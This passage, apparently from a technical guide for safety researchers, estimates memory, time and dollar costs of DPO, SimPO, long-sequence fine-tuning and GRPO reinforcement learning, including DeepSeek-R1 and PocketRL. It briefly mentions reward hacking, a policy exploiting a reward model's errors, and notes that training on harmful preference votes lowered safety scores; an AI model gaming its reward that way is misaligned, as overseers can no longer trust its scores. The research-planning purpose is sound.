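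Better data closed most of the gap. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it further, to 95.8%. Two rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model, brought it to 99.7%. The DPO model was still less helpful than the PPO model.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO and DPO differed in safety when the preferences were harmful. They suspect that volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, tend to prefer toxic answers. Training on those votes lowered a safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. That dataset accounts for all of PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points. On the other four datasets, the two methods differed by at most 0.7 points. Researchers who test DPO to learn whether bad preference data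 would corrupt a model trained with PPO could therefore overestimate the damage.

Generating the preference pairs with the model under study makes DPO a closer substitute for PPO, but it loses some of the savings. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, or about 300,000 answers, the same number as in Ai2's PPO experiments. But the experimenter can generate them all at once in large batches and reuse them for every later run.

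### SimPO, ORPO and KTO compared with DPO

Meng and colleagues started each method from the same supervised version of Llama 3 8B. The chat columns give win rates against versions of GPT-4, and the last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.2% | 3.3% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 38.7% |
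| KTO | 14.2% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 10.8% | 50.0% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 23.4% | 31.5% |

SimPO did best in chat and worst in mathematics. Only ORPO improved the mathematics score, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its supervised term. They did not test refusals or resistance to attacks. They also warn that SimPO could in principle degenerate because nothing keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

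In other studies, SimPO's lead over DPO is smaller or reversed. On the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports Arena-Hard win rates of 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports a lower benchmark average for SimPO than for DPO, 50.5 against 52.8. In that study, SimPO collapsed when trained for three passes with a β of 0.1, a common value for DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a single pass with a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

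ORPO can also fail. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on small models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the starting model scored 6.3. Five of the methods produced scores between 6.2 and 6.6, but ORPO lowered the score to 2.1. ORPO caused no such drop on another 3B model, so poorly chosen settings are a more likely cause than the objective itself.

Tuning can easily cost more than a reference-free method saves. A full grid over the values that Meng and colleagues list would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO, which also requires setting the margin γ. With one pass over UltraFeedback per run, the grid would cost about $100 for DPO and $300 for SimPO. Real sweeps cost more. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 771 H100-hours of training and 151 of evaluation for its DPO experiments on Llama 3 8B, or about $2,770 in total.

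## Fine-tuning on very long texts: Arctic Long Sequence Training

The answers in UltraFeedback are short, so weights, gradients and optimizer state took most of the memory in the PPO and DPO runs. On long texts, activations can take more than all three together. In *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025), Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues at the data company Snowflake found that standard software for fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a server with eight H100s ran out of memory beyond about 32,000 tokens. They then changed the software so that the same server could train on a single text of 3.7 million tokens.

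Safety researchers run into this limit when they train on reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, or on transcripts of software agents. *StreamBP* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the reasoning traces used for supervised fine-tuning at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with some over 100,000. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, gives a minimum of 64,000 tokens for some of its harder environments. By comparison, the cost estimate for AuditBench assumed 1,000 tokens per chat transcript.

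### Activation memory in one layer

The usual starting point is a formula from Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. Without checkpointing, the activations of one layer take this many bytes:

sbh(34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each text and b is the number of texts a GPU processes at once. The hidden size h is the length of the vector that represents each token, and a is the number of attention heads, which compare tokens with one another in parallel. The attention part accounts for 11 of the 34, the feed-forward part for 19 and the two normalization steps for 4. The other term comes from the attention scores. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, so this part of the memory quadruples when the text doubles in length.

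FlashAttention, which most training software now uses, removes that second term. It computes the scores in small blocks and recomputes them during the backward pass, so the GPU never stores the full table. Newer models also differ in the first term. Llama has no dropout (the random switching-off of activations in older models), lets several heads share keys and values, and has an extra matrix in its feed-forward part. For such layers, Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator*, give:

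sbh(12 + 4k/a + 8f/h)

Here k is the number of key-value heads and f is the width of the feed-forward part. Llama 3.1 8B has h = 4,096, a = 32, k = 8 and f = 14,336, so the expression in brackets equals 12 + 1 + 28 = 41. The feed-forward part accounts for 30 of the 41.

### An 8B model at 32,768 tokens

With one text of 32,768 tokens, sbh is 134 million. Activations then take 5.5 GB per layer, or 176 GB for all 32 layers. Without FlashAttention, the activations of a single older-style layer of this size would take about 176 GB.

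Checkpointing keeps only the input to each layer, which takes 2sbh bytes:

2 × 32,768 × 4,096 × 32 layers = 8.6 GB

The GPU also needs 5.5 GB for the layer it is recomputing. For Llama 70B, with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, the layer inputs take 43 GB and the layer being recomputed takes 11 GB.

The loss can take far more. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 entries in its vocabulary, so one 32-bit copy of the output scores takes:

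4 × 32,768 × 128,256 = 16.8 GB

Standard software holds several copies of the scores. Luo and colleagues traced a run that kept the scores in 16 bits, again in 32 bits, and their gradients in 32 bits, which takes 10 bytes per score, or 42 GB here. Red Hat's estimator multiplies the size of a single 32-bit copy by 8/3, which gives 45 GB. A 1B model needs as much memory for the scores as a 70B model with the same vocabulary. In 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues could ignore this memory because their vocabulary had only 51,200 entries and the layers stored far more data.

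Together, the layer inputs and the loss take about 51 GB. ZeRO doesn't reduce this, because it splits the model across GPUs, but each GPU still processes a whole text. Weights, gradients, communication buffers and temporary copies have to fit in the remaining 29 GB of an H100, which helps explain why the standard set-up reached only about 32,000 tokens.

### From 32,000 to 3.7 million tokens

Bekman and colleagues' baseline already used ZeRO stage 3, checkpointing, FlashAttention and an optimizer state in ordinary memory. They then tested four more techniques on one server:

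| Added to the baseline | Longest text, in tokens | Time per step | GPU cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32,000 | 17 s | 1.4 cents |
| Chunked loss | 160,000 | 2 min 3 s | 10 cents |
| Chunked loss, text split across GPUs | 1.1 million | 9 min 24 s | $3.76 |
| The same, plus chunked feed-forward | 1.2 million | 11 min 43 s | $4.69 |
| Chunked loss, split text, layer inputs in ordinary memory | 2.4 million | 43 min 30 s | $17 |
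| All four | 3.7 million | 1 h 47 min 35 s | $43 |

In the first two rows, each of the eight GPUs trains on its own text, so a step covers eight texts. In the other rows, all eight GPUs work on the same text.

Chunking the loss means computing the scores and gradients for a few thousand tokens, then discarding them before starting the next chunk. In supervised fine-tuning, each token contributes to the loss separately, so chunking doesn't change the gradient. Chunking the loss allowed texts five times as long and takes only one setting in Hugging Face's training tools for many popular models, so it should be the first thing to try. Chunking the feed-forward part works the same way but helped much less until the layer inputs were moved off the GPU.

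Luo and colleagues compute whole layers in chunks, as well as the loss. On one 80 GB GPU, this increased the maximum text length for an 8B model with LoRA from 30,600 to 142,400 tokens. It also ran about 13% faster than ordinary checkpointing on a 4B model at 24,000 tokens, because it skips comparisons between each token and later ones, which the model doesn't use.

Korthikanti and colleagues found that training took 30% to 40% longer when the GPU recomputed every layer in full. On very long texts, much of the extra time goes into repeating the attention calculation, so storing the attention outputs can save time. When Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Untied Ulysses* with Llama 3 8B at 512,000 tokens, training became 24% faster and needed only half a gigabyte more memory per GPU.

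Moving the layer inputs to CPU memory adds little time on long texts, because the attention computation grows faster with length than the amount of data to move. Ghadia and colleagues left every seventh layer's input on the GPU, which increased speed by 2.8% at 128,000 tokens and by almost nothing at a million. *INTELLECT-3* reports that offloading raised the sequence length from 48,000 to 72,000 tokens on the same hardware, with no loss of utilization. CPU memory can also run out, since training Llama 70B on four servers with a text of 3 million tokens takes 915 GiB (982 GB) per server for the layer inputs alone.

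On a single H100, Bekman and colleagues raised the maximum sequence length from 32,000 tokens to 500,000. Both the baseline and the improved setup kept the weights in CPU memory, so the gain came from the other techniques. One step at 500,000 tokens took almost 17 minutes. On four servers they reached 15 million tokens, where one step took 7 hours 25 minutes and would cost $712. They also saw the loss become an invalid number in some runs that used the last few gigabytes of a card, so it is risky to plan on filling a GPU completely. In 454 test runs, Fujii and colleagues never ran out of memory when their estimate of memory use stayed below 80% of the card's capacity.

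### Splitting one text across GPUs

Most of a model's layers process each token separately, so eight GPUs can each take an eighth of the text. Attention is the exception, because each token needs information from all the tokens before it. Bekman and colleagues handled this with Ulysses, a method in which the GPUs exchange data just before attention so that each holds every token but only some of the attention heads. After each GPU computes attention for its heads, a second exchange returns the data to the original split.

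The main alternative, Ring Attention, leaves the tokens where they are and passes keys and values from one GPU to the next. It moves more data, but the number of heads doesn't limit how many GPUs it can use. Ulysses can use at most one GPU per head, or 32 for Llama 8B, and the heads must divide evenly among the GPUs.

In March 2026, Hugging Face's *Ulysses Sequence Parallelism* (2026) announced support for the method in the company's standard training libraries. In the accompanying test, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on four H100s used 22.8 GB per GPU at 8,000 tokens, 35.0 GB at 32,000 and 66.0 GB at 96,000. The run failed at 128,000 tokens.

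Splitting a text also lowers the minimum batch size that sharding imposes, since eight GPUs can now make an update from one text. Keeping the original batch size then requires adding up gradients over eight texts before each update. When Hugging Face matched the two set-ups in this way on four GPUs, the losses differed by at most 0.000005 over 20 steps. It is still worth checking that splitting does not reduce accuracy, because *INTELLECT-3* reports that passing keys and values between GPUs allowed training on 256,000 tokens but lowered accuracy, so the final run did not use the method.

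With AuditBench's set-up, texts of 32,768 tokens would need to be split across GPUs. A rank-64 LoRA on Llama 70B takes 153 GB, or 38 GB on each of four H100s. If each GPU had its own text of that length, the layer inputs would bring the total to 81 GB per GPU, which is more than an H100 holds, even before counting the loss. If all four shared one text, each would need about 11 GB for layer inputs and 11 GB for the loss, for a total of about 60 GB.

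### Why adapters save less on long texts

LoRA freezes W, but it still needs the activations to train A. For one token with input x, if g is the gradient that arrives at the layer's output, the gradients are:

full fine-tuning, for W: gxᵀ

LoRA, for A: (α/r)Bᵀgxᵀ

The gradients of the full weight matrix and of LoRA's matrix A both contain x, the layer's full input, so the GPU must store or recompute x in both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-LoRA* that only B can be trained from the compressed input Ax. *LeMo* (2025) notes that LoRA adds a little activation memory because the GPU also holds the adapter's intermediate results.

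The saving therefore shrinks as the text gets longer. For Llama 8B with checkpointing and one text at a time, the totals for full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA are:

| Tokens | Ordinary loss: full / LoRA | Ratio | Chunked loss: full / LoRA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 131 / 20 GB | 6.6 | 129 / 18 GB | 7.3 |
| 32,768 | 179 / 67 GB | 2.7 | 142 / 31 GB | 4.6 |
| 131,072 | 330 / 219 GB | 1.5 | 184 / 73 GB | 2.5 |

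With 32,768-token sequences, chunking the loss saves 36 GB of memory in a LoRA run. QLoRA could save less than half as much, because it compresses only the frozen weights, which take up 16 GB.

Luo and colleagues found that a 4B model on one 80 GB card could train on sequences of up to 28,500 tokens with full fine-tuning and 36,500 with LoRA, only 28% more. With DPO, which processes two answers per prompt, the limits were 18,700 and 32,200. These figures probably understate LoRA's advantage, because the team must have moved or reduced the optimizer state for full fine-tuning. They also fully fine-tuned an 8B model on the same card, which would need 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

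Training fewer parameters doesn't solve the problem. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with IA3, which trains about one forty-fifth as many parameters. On reasoning tasks with a 1B model, IA3 used 19.8 GB and LoRA used 19.1 GB. The paper's own adapter used 13.6 GB by working on an average over the whole text, but it did worse than LoRA at summarizing. CARE-LoRA keeps Ax and approximates x from it, which cuts peak memory by up to about 20% but makes the gradient for A inexact. For a safety experiment, chunking and offloading are better first choices because they leave the training calculation unchanged.

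### What long texts cost

To the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, *MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training large models on one GPU, adds 12Lhs² operations per text for attention, where L is the number of layers. A model reads only earlier tokens, so efficient software needs about half of that. For N parameters, the total is:

6Ns + 6Lhs²

The two terms are equal when s = N/(Lh), which is about 61,000 tokens for Llama 8B and 107,000 for Llama 70B. At 32,768 tokens, attention adds 54% to the 8B model's compute and 31% to the 70B model's.

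Training costs more per token on longer texts. Ghadia and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on texts of up to 5 million tokens on one H100 server, using a system that reduces memory by processing a few attention heads at a time. At the speeds they measured, training on a million tokens costs $0.37 when each text is 128,000 tokens long, $1.76 when it is a million and $8.48 when it is 5 million. The estimate for short texts at 40% utilization is about $0.10.

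Recent systems need even less hardware. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the Memory Barrier*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a context of 4 million tokens on a single H200 by processing the text in chunks and recomputing activations as needed. The attention computation stays the same, so one GPU would need far longer than a server.

### Packing, cutting and dropping

Datasets usually mix long and short texts. Packing joins several short texts into one sequence so that the GPU doesn't waste work on padding, but the software must then prevent tokens from attending to earlier texts in the sequence. A full attention mask, the table of which tokens can attend to which, would take 31 GB at 125,000 tokens, so long-context software instead gives each token a position number that restarts with each text. Bekman and colleagues warn that one common attention setting in Hugging Face's library ignored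 these numbers at the time, so tokens could attend to unrelated examples. In a study of insecure code, the model would then have other insecure examples in its context during training.

Bekman and colleagues caution that a model trained on short texts packed into long sequences will not learn to handle long texts.

Researchers without enough memory often cut texts at a maximum length or drop the long ones. A reasoning trace ends with its answer, so cutting the trace removes the answer. Cutting an agent transcript may remove the misbehaviour under study, if it comes near the end. Dropping long examples tends to remove the hardest tasks, since those often take the most tokens. If the harmful examples are longer than the harmless controls, a single length limit also changes the harmful dataset more, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the harmful content.

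There is little direct evidence of how much this affects safety results. The effect on general ability may be small, because a model that already handles long texts can keep doing so after fine-tuning on short instructions. This gives less reason to expect a small effect on a behaviour that only appears after tens of thousands of tokens.

Cost is rarely a good reason to shorten training transcripts. Training a 70B model on 6,000 agent transcripts of 30,000 tokens each would take 68 GPU-hours at 40% utilization and cost $204. Cutting every transcript to 8,000 tokens would lower the cost to $46 but discard almost three quarters of the text. If limited memory makes cutting necessary, the researcher can report how many examples it affected in each dataset and repeat one run at full length on a smaller model.

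## Reinforcement learning with long reasoning: DeepSeek-R1 and PocketRL

Bekman and colleagues trained on long texts that already existed, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training texts, often with thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer. Long texts therefore take up GPU memory during generation as well as training. At the expensive end of the price range, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 512 GPUs for nearly twelve days. At the low end, Du (2026) trained a 7B model in *PocketRL* on one gaming card in under eight hours for $4.71.

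Both runs rewarded answers that a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, first applied this to a base model without supervised fine-tuning, producing R1-Zero. During training, the share of problems the model solved in a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

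### One GRPO step

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method DeepSeek used, is a version of PPO without a value model. A text-generation engine, such as the open-source program vLLM, first writes a group of answers to each question. DeepSeek used groups of 16. A program then gives each answer i a score rᵢ, for instance 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage compares that score with the rest of the group:

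Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. When all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though it took as much compute to generate as any other. This problem is greatest early in training, when most answers are wrong, and late, when most are right. Pang and Wang (2026) discarded such groups when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*.

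The trainer then changes the weights to increase the following, using the same A for the whole answer:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β(π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1)

Here ρ and π₀ mean the same as in PPO, except that ρ covers the whole answer. The β term again penalizes drift from the reference model. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the engine, which starts answering the next questions.

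DeepSeek's software moved each model out of GPU memory as soon as its stage ended, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper with its supplement. With the same approach, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s would need the following:

| Stage | In the memory of each GPU |
|---|---|
| Generating answers | 16 GB of 16-bit weights, plus the KV cache |
| Scoring and computing advantages | Almost nothing, because the CPU does the work |
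| Computing the reference's probabilities | 2 GB of sharded weights, plus the layer in use |
| Updating the policy | 16 GB of sharded weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus activations |
| Sending new weights | The trainer's 16 GB and the engine's new 16 GB copy |

The update can still nearly fill a GPU's memory. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) measured a peak of 62.6 GB per GPU when updating this model on eight A100s, even with school mathematics problems as training data.

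Dropping PPO's value model reduces the total memory for an 8B model whose answers are scored by a program from 272 GB to 144 GB. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, it saves 10.7 terabytes, the memory of 134 H100s. A value model is also hard to train on long reasoning, because it has to predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be correct, and a reasoning model often revises its earlier steps. On a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO in mathematics. Careful tuning of that setting nearly closed the gap but required extra runs.

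### The KV cache

The KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. In 16 bits, one token takes:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

At 128 KiB (131,072 bytes) per token, the cache for a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 4 GiB, or 4.3 GB. An H100 that also holds the model's 16 GB of weights has room for at most 14 rollouts of that length. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that, which doubles the cache for the longest answers.

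### Why generation takes most of the time

To generate one token for one answer, the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights from its memory and performs about 16 billion operations with them. At about 3,350 GB per second, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds at full speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Generating many answers at once helps, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But the GPU must also read every answer's cache:

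time per token step = (weights + KV cache of all answers in progress) / memory bandwidth

Training has no such problem, because the whole answer already exists and the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel.

The estimates below are for training Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s for 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt (102,400 rollouts in all). They assume that generation achieves half the theoretical memory bandwidth, that about 50 GB per GPU is available for the cache, and that training runs at 40% utilization.

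| | 2,000 tokens per answer | 16,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 205 million | 1.64 billion |
| KV cache per finished answer | 0.26 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Average answers in progress per GPU | 64 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 4,400 | 1,210 |
| Generation | 13 GPU-hours | 375 GPU-hours |
| Training | 7 GPU-hours | 70 GPU-hours |
| Total cost | $60 | $1,340 |

Making the answers eight times as long makes the run 22 times as expensive. Most of the increase comes from each answer's larger cache, which leaves room for fewer answers at once and takes longer to read at each step. Computing the reference model's probabilities would add about a third to the figure in the training row.

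### Waiting for the longest answer

The estimates in the table are for answers of equal length. If answers instead average 2,000 tokens but one answer per step runs to 32,768, then under the same assumptions the other 511 finish in about 30 seconds and the last one takes about 6 minutes. Over 200 steps, waiting for the longest answer uses about 145 GPU-hours, or $435, which is seven times the cost of the original run.

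DeepSeek reduced this waste by generating 8,192 answers at a time and splitting them into 16 batches, one for each of the next 16 updates. The GPUs then waited for the slowest answers once every 16 updates instead of at every update, but the last batch came from a policy 15 updates old. To finish the longest answers sooner, DeepSeek also used speculative decoding, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together.

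The cheapest remedy is to lower the length limit, but this can change the result. Both accuracy and answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit, so a team that kept the old limit would have underestimated what the training could do. However, many very long answers are failures. When Pang and Wang gave their trained model harder problems than it had seen in training, most of its failures were loops in which it listed possible answers until it reached the token limit.

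Scoring answers can also slow down a run. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because evaluating each answer took so long, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the time it takes to start software sandboxes as a major overhead.

### Shared GPUs, separate GPUs and asynchronous training

When generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, as in DeepSeek's run, no GPU can start training until the last answer is finished. The alternative is to give each job its own GPUs. *RLPE* (2026), a study that trains a 9B model to write prompts, used two B200s for training, one for generation and two for a model that graded the results. Fifty steps took 9 to 14 hours, or 45 to 70 GPU-hours. At the B200 price of $9.52 per GPU-hour, that costs about $430 to $670.

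Using separate GPUs for generation and training doesn't save anything by itself, because one group is idle while the other works. In Ai2's 405B run, generation took about 550 seconds per iteration. If the 240 training GPUs were idle throughout, each iteration wasted 37 GPU-hours, or $110.

Asynchronous training removes most of this waiting. The engine generates the next batch with its current weights while the trainer trains on the previous one. The time per step then falls from the sum of generation and training to whichever takes longer, so if the two take equally long, the run finishes in half the time. The drawback is that the answers come from an older policy. The ratio ρ corrects for this as long as the two policies are similar, but clipping removes much of the training signal from answers that are far out of date.

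The trainer also has to send new weights to the engine after each update. With full fine-tuning of an 8B model, that means sending 16 GB. With LoRA, it can send only the adapter. A rank-1 adapter on all of Llama 8B's layer matrices has 2.6 million parameters, which take about 5 MB. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026), a Hugging Face post from September 2026, describes a system that passes such adapters through shared online storage. The trainer and the engines run on separate machines and don't need the fast links that made Ai2's run difficult. The experiments in the next case suggest that LoRA also reduces performance very little here.

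### When the engine and the trainer disagree

Even with the same weights, the engine and the trainer give slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they use different GPU routines and the engine often uses a lower-precision number format for speed. The answers therefore come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's.

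Some memory savings make the difference too large to correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that an 8-bit KV cache produced a divergence of 7.61 per token between the two, 152 times the acceptable level. In one mixture-of-experts model, compressing the engine's weights with AWQ changed the top-ranked expert in 31% of cases. But a 4-bit base is not always harmful. The guide also reports that a 32B model in NF4, the format used by QLoRA, matched its 16-bit version on five benchmarks over four seeds.

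Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, reduce the disagreement and the memory use together. They split the difference in log probability into three parts:

log π(engine) − log π(trainer) ≈ δ(weights) + δ(activations) + δ(routines)

The first two parts come from the engine's rounding of weights and activations to 8 bits, and the last comes from differences in the GPU routines. The trainer typically keeps its own 16-bit copy of the frozen base model. EpiLoRA instead trains the adapter directly on the engine's 8-bit weights, which removes the weight part and means the trainer and engine can share one copy. An optional engine that keeps activations in 16 bits also removes the activation part.

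Two 16-bit copies of a 27B model take 108 GB of memory, more than an H100 has. EpiLoRA trains a 27B model on a single L40S, a 48 GB data-centre card.

EpiLoRA also speeds up generation with adapters. In a 16-bit model, BA can be added to the weight matrix once, but in an 8-bit model rounding may erase the small changes, so engines compute the adapter separately for every token. On H100-class GPUs, this adds 42% to 55% to a layer's time when the engine generates a single answer. EpiLoRA starts the multiplication by A first, overlaps it with the large multiplication by W, and adds B's contribution as it writes the output. This cut the time per token by up to 24% for a single adapter. A 200-step GRPO run on a 9B model took 7.2 GPU-hours on one L40S, which would cost $22 even at the H100 price.

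### DeepSeek-R1's bill

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. After R1-Zero, the team trained R1 itself in several stages that alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The supplement gives these figures:

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 GPUs, 198 hours | 101,000 | $304,000 |
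| Creating supervised data | Not specified | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| R1 | 512 GPUs, 80 hours | 41,000 | $123,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $442,000 |

The widely reported total of $294,000 assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Neither total includes pretraining the base model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, reports that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 55 days on 2,048 H800s and cost $5.6 million. That is about 2.7 million GPU-hours, 18 times as many as all the R1 stages together. The totals also leave out salaries, the annotators who rewrote and checked reasoning traces, and earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s. Safety researchers can download the base model for free, so the missing pretraining cost matters little to them. The missing trials matter more because a new experiment will need its own.

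R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 512 answers each, or 5.3 million in total. Including training, each answer took an average of 69 GPU-seconds and cost 5.7 cents. At that rate, a 200-update experiment would take 1,950 GPU-hours and cost $5,800. It would need at least 17 servers of eight H100s just to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state.

Supervised fine-tuning took far less GPU time. The largest supervised stage used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one pass would take about 670 GPU-hours at 40% utilization, less than 1% of the time spent on R1-Zero.

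Large reinforcement learning runs still require a lot of computing time. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one training step on the later DeepSeek-V3.2 took 50 minutes on 512 of Huawei's Ascend processors, or 427 processor-hours. R1-Zero used 156 GPU-hours for each round of 8,192 answers and 16 updates, although the chips and batch sizes are not directly comparable.

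### PocketRL: a 7B model on one gaming card

The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and full fine-tuning of a 7B model normally takes 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, before activations and the KV cache. Du reduced memory use by 84% without moving anything to the CPU. If that reduction is from the usual 112 GB, it leaves 18 GB.

The first technique, ActGRA, compresses the gradients and Adam's averages. Because each token contributes gxᵀ to the gradient of a weight matrix, every row of the full gradient G is a combination of the layer's inputs x. PocketRL uses a QR factorization, a standard way to find perpendicular directions that span a set of vectors, to fit a small basis Q to those inputs. It then keeps only the compressed gradient:

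GQ, with G ≈ (GQ)Qᵀ

If W has k columns and Q has r directions, GQ is k/r times smaller than G, and so are Adam's averages. Earlier methods used random directions, which on average keep r/k of the gradient's squared size, or about 3% with 128 directions out of 4,096. Directions fitted to the inputs keep much more, because the gradient lies along the inputs. Unlike LoRA, PocketRL changes the model's own weights.

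PocketRL also avoids keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. It trains 16-bit weights and stores 4 extra bits for each to record the rounding error. If those bits extend the number's precision, they make the gaps between neighbouring values 16 times smaller. For weights near 0.02, the gap shrinks from 0.00012 to 0.0000076, so an update of 0.00001 is no longer lost. DeepSeek's learning rate of 0.000003 would still be less than half the gap, so very low rates might also need random rounding.

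For a 7B model, the weights and the extra half byte per parameter take 17.5 GB, nearly all of the estimated 18 GB. The engine generates text from the same 16-bit weights, which avoids a second copy. About 14 GB of the card remains for activations or the KV cache. If the cache takes as much memory per token as Llama 8B's, 14 GB would hold about 50 answers of 2,000 tokens but only three of 32,768, so long reasoning would still be slow on one card even though PocketRL makes the model fit.

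Du calls the 7B model competitive and says it cost less than 9% as much as comparable models, which implies that those cost at least $52. Even if the model is equally accurate, the compressed gradient could change what else it learns, as LoRA did in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. One matched run with ordinary full fine-tuning would be a sensible check before using PocketRL to study side effects of training.

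Du also used the method to train a larger, 27B model on four RTX 5090s, cutting the cost of each step by more than 77% compared with similar software. In June 2025, Shin had trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on a 16 GB gaming card (*Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?*).

### Bills between the extremes

Full fine-tuning of a 7B model with GRPO typically takes about a day on eight H100s, or 192 GPU-hours, and costs $576. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that a published training recipe using 8,000 problems takes 240 H100-hours, which would cost $720 at the same hourly rate.

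Small LoRA runs are much cheaper. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, using rank-16 LoRA on a single RTX 5090. Each run used four rollouts per prompt for about 1,750 steps and took about nine hours, which would cost roughly $5 at the hourly rate implied by PocketRL's bill.

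| Run | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketRL, 7B | One RTX 5090 | Under 8 | $4.71 |
| Zouak and colleagues, 4B with LoRA | One RTX 5090 | 9 | About $5 |
| EpiLoRA, 9B with LoRA | One L40S | 7.2 | At most $22 |
| *RLPE*, 9B | Five B200s | 45 to 70 | $430 to $670 |
| Typical full fine-tuning, 7B | Eight H100s | 192 | $576 |
| R1-Zero and R1, 671B | 512 H800s | 147,000 | $442,000 |

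These runs differ in model size, answer length and number of rollouts, so the table is useful for estimating budgets but doesn't rank the methods.

Scoring rollouts with a commercial model can cost more than the GPUs. *MemBuilder* (2026), which trains models to maintain a long-term memory of conversations, spent $581 on calls to GPT-4.1-mini to score 96,000 rollouts. In the worked example above, generating slightly more rollouts of 2,000 tokens each and training on them costs $60. Zouak and colleagues' checking program took only 0.13 seconds per answer, but checking the roughly 56,000 rollouts in one run would still take two hours if done one at a time.

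DeepSeek avoided using reward models to score reasoning tasks because the policy may learn to exploit their errors, which is known as reward hacking. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates.

Zouak and colleagues' results show why a researcher might pay for reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-4B recognized 27% of true theorems as true. Supervised fine-tuning on counterexamples alone reduced this to zero, because every statement in the training data was false. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success then raised it to 65%, while a version that also gave partial credit reached 34%. Both versions had the same main score, finding valid counterexamples to half of the false statements in the test.

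## LoRA against full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning: the Thinking Machines experiments

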